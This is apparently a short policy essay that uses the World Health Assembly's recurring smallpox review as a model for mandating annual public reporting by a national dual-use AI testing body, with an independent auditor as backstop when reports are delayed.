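More than 45 years after declaring smallpox eradicated, the World Health Assembly still discusses it regularly. Its resolutions require WHO to report on progress every year, and member states review whether to keep the remaining virus stocks, what research to allow and how to manage the vaccine reserves. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) credits this routine with keeping attention on the disease, because it is on the agenda even when nothing has gone wrong. A proposal now before WHO would also schedule a full discussion every four years.

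The routine has not solved every problem. GPEI notes that political will and funding tend to fade, and that member states have said little about what to do with the ageing vaccine reserves, partly because newer vaccines cost so much. It also finds a gap in responsibility for related diseases such as mpox, so a standing item on one disease does not ensure that anyone deals with the next. Annual reports also did not prevent gaps of three years or more between inspections of the two authorised laboratories.

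No international assembly has a similar mandate for dual-use AI, so a national parliament is the nearest equivalent. A law could require the testing body to present its scorecard on a fixed date each year and answer questions about it, even if it found nothing that year. Officials would still need the quarterly figures, because AI changes much faster than a frozen virus stock.

The duty to report should not depend on a minister's approval. CISA finished a draft assessment of risks to the chemical sector in February 2025, but in May 2026 it still had no publication date because the administration was reviewing the underlying policy. The last completed assessment dated from 2015. If an AI testing body missed its deadline, an independent auditor could publish the scorecard instead, leaving any missing figures blank.
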